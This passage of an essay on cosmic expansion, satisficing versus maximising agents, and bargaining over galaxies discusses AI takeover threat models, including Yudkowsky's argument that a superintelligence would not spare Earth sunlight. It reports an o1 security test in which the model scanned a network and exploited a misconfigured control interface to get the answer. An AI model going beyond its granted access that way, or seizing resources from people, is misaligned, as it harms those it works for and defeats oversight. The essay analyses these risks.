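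Reflection might also fail to produce an answer. Sandberg doubts that all rational beings would eventually arrive at the same ethics, and can imagine people still arguing in billions of years. A civilisation could use Schmidtz's time limit and stop reflecting after a million years. It could then rule out the goods that had turned out to be trivial and divide its resources among those that still had serious support. *What kinds of grand futures are there?* puts the deadline for reaching remote galaxies at about 100 billion years, so a million years would use a hundred-thousandth of the time available.

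All this assumes that the civilisation can make everybody wait. Sandberg expects that people who want to maximise happiness may race to convert as much matter as they can into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure possible. A few of them with one self-replicating probe could begin while everyone else was still thinking, and the others would lose their say over any galaxy this group reached first.

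## What happens when agents with different aims share the universe

A satisficer leaves most of the universe alone, but that doesn't stop others from taking the rest. Suppose ten civilisations share the 20 billion galaxies within reach. Nine settle one galaxy each and want no more. The tenth wants to make as much cheesecake as possible. Unless somebody stops it, the tenth takes all the remaining galaxies, and the universe ends up with almost as much cheesecake as if all ten had wanted only cheesecake.

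### How expansion selects for more expansion

The expanding civilisation could start out much rarer than one in ten. Suppose Earth founds 1,000 colonies, and each starts its own line of descendants. In 999 lines, every colony founds one new colony and then stops. In the last line, every colony founds two. Twenty generations later, the 999 restrained lines have 999 new colonies in total, and the other line has 1,048,576. This happens without any conflict or change in aims. The economist Robin Hanson describes the same process in *The Great Filter*, where colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to reproduce become outnumbered.

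In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled how competition shapes the colonisation of space. In the model, probes called seeds land at stars, use the resources there to grow, and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over an empty star, so it goes to whoever lands first. Colonies act independently and have different aims, and the process has run long enough for selection to determine which colonies are at the frontier.

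The number of seeds from one star that survive the journey to the next is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the amount of resources the colony has gathered by launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Suppose a colony can afford a million seeds and one in a thousand survives, so that G is 1,000. A rival line could launch sooner or aim for more distant stars, and lose more seeds on the way. It would have fewer successors, but they would be further ahead. A third line could overtake the second in the same way. This stops only when G falls to 1. A colony at the very front then spends everything it has gathered on a million seeds and expects one of them to survive.

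This pressure makes tougher seeds extremely valuable. If a seed has the same chance of being destroyed in every light year it travels, making it twice as tough reduces A to its square root. At the front, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million seeds that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. In this model, the trivial good is expansion itself rather than cheesecake, because an agent that stopped to make cheesecake at every star would fall behind just as a satisficer would. Much of the matter would go unused, because mining a star or collecting most of its light takes too long to be worthwhile. Hanson suggests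 that such a wave of colonists may have passed our region already, which would explain why we see so much unused starlight.

The conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold, such as selection acting over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, whereas probes that cross enormous distances in one flight would go through only a few generations. In an online exchange, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Wei Dai asked whether selection pressure might apply only at the borders between regions and leave their interiors mostly untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

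His list of omissions includes slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might use what the first wave left behind. These colonists would still have a lot of room, since a wave from the same origin at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

A more important objection is that an agent can race first and pursue its real aim later. If its probes carry extra instructions for what to do after the race, the added weight might slow them by one part in a billion. They would then arrive about five years late after travelling five billion light years at close to the speed of light. The reachable universe is finite, so the race ends, and an agent that has kept up can then turn its galaxies into cheesecake or flourishing lives. Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the first version of this argument he knows of came from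 the researcher Carl Shulman. The strategy requires an agent to be patient, able to defend what it has claimed, and able to keep its goals from drifting on the way. Assadi thinks AI systems might prevent this drift with digital error correction.

So selection removes satisficers, because they stop expanding early, but it needn't remove kind agents. A civilisation that wants as many flourishing lives as possible has the same reason to expand quickly as an agent that wants as much cheesecake as possible.

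### What could stop the race

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future in which competition produces an outcome almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land. It therefore supported more people, and farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory.

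He argues that a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence could each prevent an evolutionary future. If that future is inevitable without at least one of them, it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. For example, the chance of no world government might be 60 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination in that case 60 per cent, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives at least an 18 per cent chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside the chance that extinction or an AI takeover happens first.

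A world government could forbid the race, but it would have to last. Assadi notes that even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time ahead.

Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Everybody moved one spot along each day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. Civilisations in different galaxies would find this much harder, because one of them could break the agreement millions of years before the others could see it.

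They would also have to agree early, because a probe that leaves ten years after another at the same speed never catches it. Hanson thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he argues that whether our descendants treat space greedily or gently depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If the race begins with the first launch, much of that era may come before anyone has left the solar system.

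A strong advantage for defence would help a satisficer keep what it already has. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. Cosmic expansion will eventually isolate groups of galaxies in a similar way. Good defences would let the nine contented civilisations keep their nine galaxies, but wouldn't protect the unclaimed ones. They would also help the cheesecake agent keep whatever it had taken.

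### A little sunlight for Earth

Without such defences, a satisficer depends on its neighbours leaving it alone. Humanity could be in this position beside a superintelligence. Some people are reassured by the size of the solar system, arguing that a superintelligence would not need Earth when so much matter and energy is available elsewhere.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, replies that an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sunlight if it left a gap for Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault won't send somebody $77.18 just because he can easily afford it. He might spend it on something he wanted, but his wanting it would explain the payment far better than his wealth would.

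A rough estimate shows how much a maximiser could lose by leaving the gap open. Suppose the AI's power doubles every year at first. Giving up 4.5 × 10^-10 of it then delays everything that follows by about a fiftieth of a second. Ord estimates that a year's delay loses one five-billionth of the universe humanity could affect, so this delay loses about 10^-19 of it. That is more than a thousand of the 10^22 star systems within reach. A cheesecake maximiser with linear value and no interest in people would therefore close the gap.

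Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that humans could trade for their sunlight. This hope draws on David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to get 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45 to get the same amount of food.

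Ricardo's law compares trading with a neighbour to ignoring it, but seizing the neighbour's land may yield more than either. If humans can use Earth's sunlight to make goods worth 1 to the AI, and the AI can use the same light to make goods worth 5, no trade will give it a reason to leave the light to humans. Yudkowsky compares this to the position of horses after cars arrived. The horses could still work, but their work didn't always pay for their hay.

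All this assumes that at least one AI wants all the sunlight. An AI content with a few gigawatts would be no threat to Earth, but Yudkowsky thinks its developers would replace it. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some other company would carry on. This is the same selection argument, except that customers and investors do the selecting instead of the frontier. Building a safe satisficer may therefore make little difference if developers then replace it with an AI that wants more.

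Yudkowsky adds that training on hard problems makes AI systems persistent. His example is a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, in which the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the answer. This is good evidence that a model will go to unexpected lengths for a limited goal, but much weaker evidence that it would seek unlimited resources. Companies have an obvious reason to build an AI that keeps trying to cure cancer despite setbacks, but less reason to build one that keeps seeking more after it has succeeded.

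He answers that training might leave an AI with a hundred different goals, and it takes only one that can always use a little more energy to make the AI want all the sunlight. In the earlier allocation example with one logarithmic and one linear good, everything left over likewise went to the linear one. But the essay mostly asserts that training would produce such a goal.

### Whether slight kindness would be enough

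Arnault is an awkward example because, as commenters on the essay point out, he has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in question. Anyone who guessed that he would spare a little for the less fortunate was right. Others say that humanity is asking for only one Earth, and to keep something it already has.

The first of these points does not defeat Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns an AI with no interest in people at all. Arnault would run out of money before making three billion gifts of $77, and he could spend it on far more than three billion things. The objection does show that the real disagreement is about whether an AI would care about people slightly.

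Plenty of horses are still alive even though they are no longer economically useful, because some humans enjoy having them around. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI agrees that an AI that felt this way about humans wouldn't kill them, but says nobody knows how to make an AI that feels this way.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, an overview of the dispute, he finds it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice, as humans are to animals. In the comments on Soares's post, he puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50 per cent than 99. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly concludes that large fractions of humanity would die but that extinction seems unlikely, though it warns that the subject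 is very speculative.

How much a slightly kind AI would protect weaker creatures depends on the form its kindness takes. It might set aside a fixed share of its resources for them. One trillionth of the Sun's output is less than the sunlight Earth receives, but still hundreds of times the 800 gigawatts that eight billion human bodies run on. Once the AI controlled a galaxy, the same share would be enough for millions of Earths. But if the AI instead values cheesecake linearly and adds a fixed value for Earth, it would protect Earth only if that fixed value exceeded the value of the thousand or so star systems lost because of the gap. One of the essay's commenters makes the same distinction between caring a little and caring enough.

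An AI's kindness could also go wrong. Another commenter fears that whatever made an AI care slightly about people might make it care a great deal about a distorted version of them, and lead it to lock everyone in a pleasure dome. Humans similarly breed and confine the pets they keep for company, and decide when the animals die.

Another commenter suggests that an AI might spare humanity to protect its reputation. The AI can't be sure that it will never meet another superintelligence, and killing its own creators might make it look like a bad partner. Preserving Earth would take few of its resources. Others reply that another superintelligence may regard humans as no more able to make agreements than rocks, in which case sparing them wouldn't show that the AI is trustworthy.

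Even if one of these arguments is correct, very little of the universe is saved, because an AI that spares Earth out of slight kindness can still fill every other star system with cheesecake.

### When both sides can have almost everything

An AI with no kindness might still prefer a deal to a fight, and a deal requires it to give up least when the other side wants little. Suppose a group of villagers wants 20 of the 20 billion galaxies, or one in a billion, and gains nothing from more. The cheesecake agent values each additional galaxy equally. Each side's best possible outcome scores 1. If they fight over everything with even odds, each expects 0.5, before counting the damage. If they divide the galaxies, the villagers score 1 and the cheesecake agent scores 0.999999999.

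The two sides don't need to be equally strong. If the cheesecake agent has a probability p of losing everything in a war, it expects 1 − p from fighting, and it prefers the deal whenever

p > 0.000000001

An agent whose aims need few resources has a great advantage in bargaining, because its rivals would give up so little by satisfying them that doing so is worthwhile to avoid even a very remote risk of defeat. Similarly, an AI would do better to leave Earth its sunlight if humans had more than about a one in two billion chance of stopping it and sparing them removed that risk.

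That condition may not hold, since people who keep their freedom may also keep their ability to cause trouble. The villagers have a similar worry about the cheesecake agent. Assadi describes two countries that agree one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60–40 and avoid fighting, but the stronger country might use its larger share to demand more. The cheesecake agent would be in a far stronger position after the deal, with all but 20 of the galaxies.

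Assadi discusses Bostrom and Shulman's idea that rivals could build "treaty bots", machines designed to enforce an agreement on both of them. He isn't sure that the two sides could trust a machine they had built together. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that appeared to work properly but could secretly give false results. The winning program could pass an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, letting a country get credit for dismantling it.

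Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, is more optimistic about enforcement. They expect that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible and negotiation very easy. In their example, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and total utilitarians take all the other galaxies. Both groups get nearly the best future they can imagine, and this might work even if one of them were a small minority. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend giving a small share of resources to views that are this easy to satisfy. This is the same hedge as Sandberg's villages, except that here the people who hold those views can bargain for their share themselves.

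### When both sides want everything

Suppose the villagers are replaced by an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and that it controls 40 per cent of the galaxies while the cheesecake agent controls 60. If each sees no value in the other's product, they score 0.4 and 0.6. Moving a galaxy from one to the other helps the recipient exactly as much as it hurts the giver, so no other division can raise both scores. Both agents can still gain from avoiding war. If a war would destroy a tenth of the galaxies and each side's chance of winning matched its share, they would expect only 0.36 and 0.54 from fighting.

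They could do better if they wanted different resources. If one agent needed only planets and the other only starlight, and each started with half of both, they could swap and each go from 0.5 to 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention differences over location, timing and risk. One group might want resources soon while another might not mind waiting, or one might be more willing to bet that aliens haven't already settled a distant galaxy.

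The two sides could also make something they both value. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each side has half the galaxies, and a shared galaxy gives each side 90 per cent of the value it would get from having that galaxy to itself. By sharing all the galaxies, each side would go from 50 to 90 per cent of the value it could get from having them all. This wouldn't work if one side wanted only cheesecake and the other only paperclips, because an atom in a paperclip can't also be used in cheesecake.

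MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that these shared goods would help much when both sides have linear aims. Each side wants the arrangement of matter that produces the most value from the resources used, and the best arrangement for one is unlikely to be close to the best for the other. Similar values may make trade harder. Two people who both want as much worship as possible, but of different gods, have little to offer each other. Either could make a better deal with someone who cared mostly about the environment.

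If the right view of value is linear, the value of the future depends largely on how many resources the people who hold it have before any trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that these people's share of those with roughly linear aims would be about ten times their share of the whole population. If one person in a thousand had the right altruistic aims, they would make up 1 per cent of that group, far below the half that a mostly great future requires.

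The guess could easily be too high. Linear aims are unusual today and altruists are unusually likely to have them, which is the reason for multiplying by ten. But very rich people may develop other linear aims once they have had enough of everything else. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5 per cent, and that they give away about $50 billion a year.

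### Threats and concentrated power

Agents can also gain by threatening to produce what others hate. Suppose a flourishing civilisation with linear value holds 30 per cent of the galaxies and the cheesecake agent holds the rest. The civilisation considers a galaxy of misery 100 times as bad as a flourishing one is good. The cheesecake agent threatens to fill a thousandth of all galaxies with misery unless it receives another tenth of the total.

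If the civilisation refuses and the agent carries out the threat, the future is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the civilisation gives in, it keeps 20 per cent of the galaxies and the future is also worth 0.2. Either way, the civilisation loses a third of the value it started with, and if it gives in, the agent can threaten it again. A firm reputation for never giving in would remove most of the reason to threaten it, but the civilisation might have to endure some of the misery before anyone believed it would refuse.

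MacAskill and Moorhouse consider threats a serious danger to any future that depends on bargaining. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. It isn't clear that all parties would accept a legal system that banned threats, or that it would last. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the subject closely, and that others hesitate to publish on it because spreading the ideas might make threats more likely.

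The table gives their conclusions about whether trade would lead to a mostly great future, assuming that some people with power hold the right view and act on it. The middle column covers the case where carrying out threats uses up a small but meaningful share of resources.

| The right view of value | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Has a ceiling, subtracts bad from good first, and gives them similar weight | Likely | Likely |
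| Has a ceiling, subtracts bad from good first, but gives bad much more weight | Unlikely | Likely |
| Has a ceiling and counts good and bad separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear | Unlikely, unless other powerful views are compatible with it and bad doesn't weigh much more than good | Unlikely, unless other powerful views are compatible with it |

Preventing threats changes the outcome in two of the four rows, which supports their view that it would be worth doing even if it meant giving up a lot. Their arguments also changed MacAskill's own estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. He once put its expected value at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, raised this to nearly 10 per cent, and then settled on 5 to 10 per cent.

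Concentrated power is another danger, because trade can't help a view that nobody in power will bargain for. Suppose one person in a thousand holds the right view. A ruling group of ten people picked at random has about a 1 per cent chance of including one of them, whereas a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include at least one. Real rulers are not picked at random, and good values may be rarer among people ambitious enough to gain power.

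Widely shared power can still produce bad deals. A majority might vote to ban something that a minority values enormously, even if allowing it would barely affect the majority. Timing matters too, because people who negotiate before they are rich may be satisfied with things they can soon get enough of. Once they have those things, only the wants they can never fully satisfy remain, and they become much harder to bargain with. That is a reason to agree on a division of the galaxies early, although an early agreement would bind people before they had much time to reflect on what they want.
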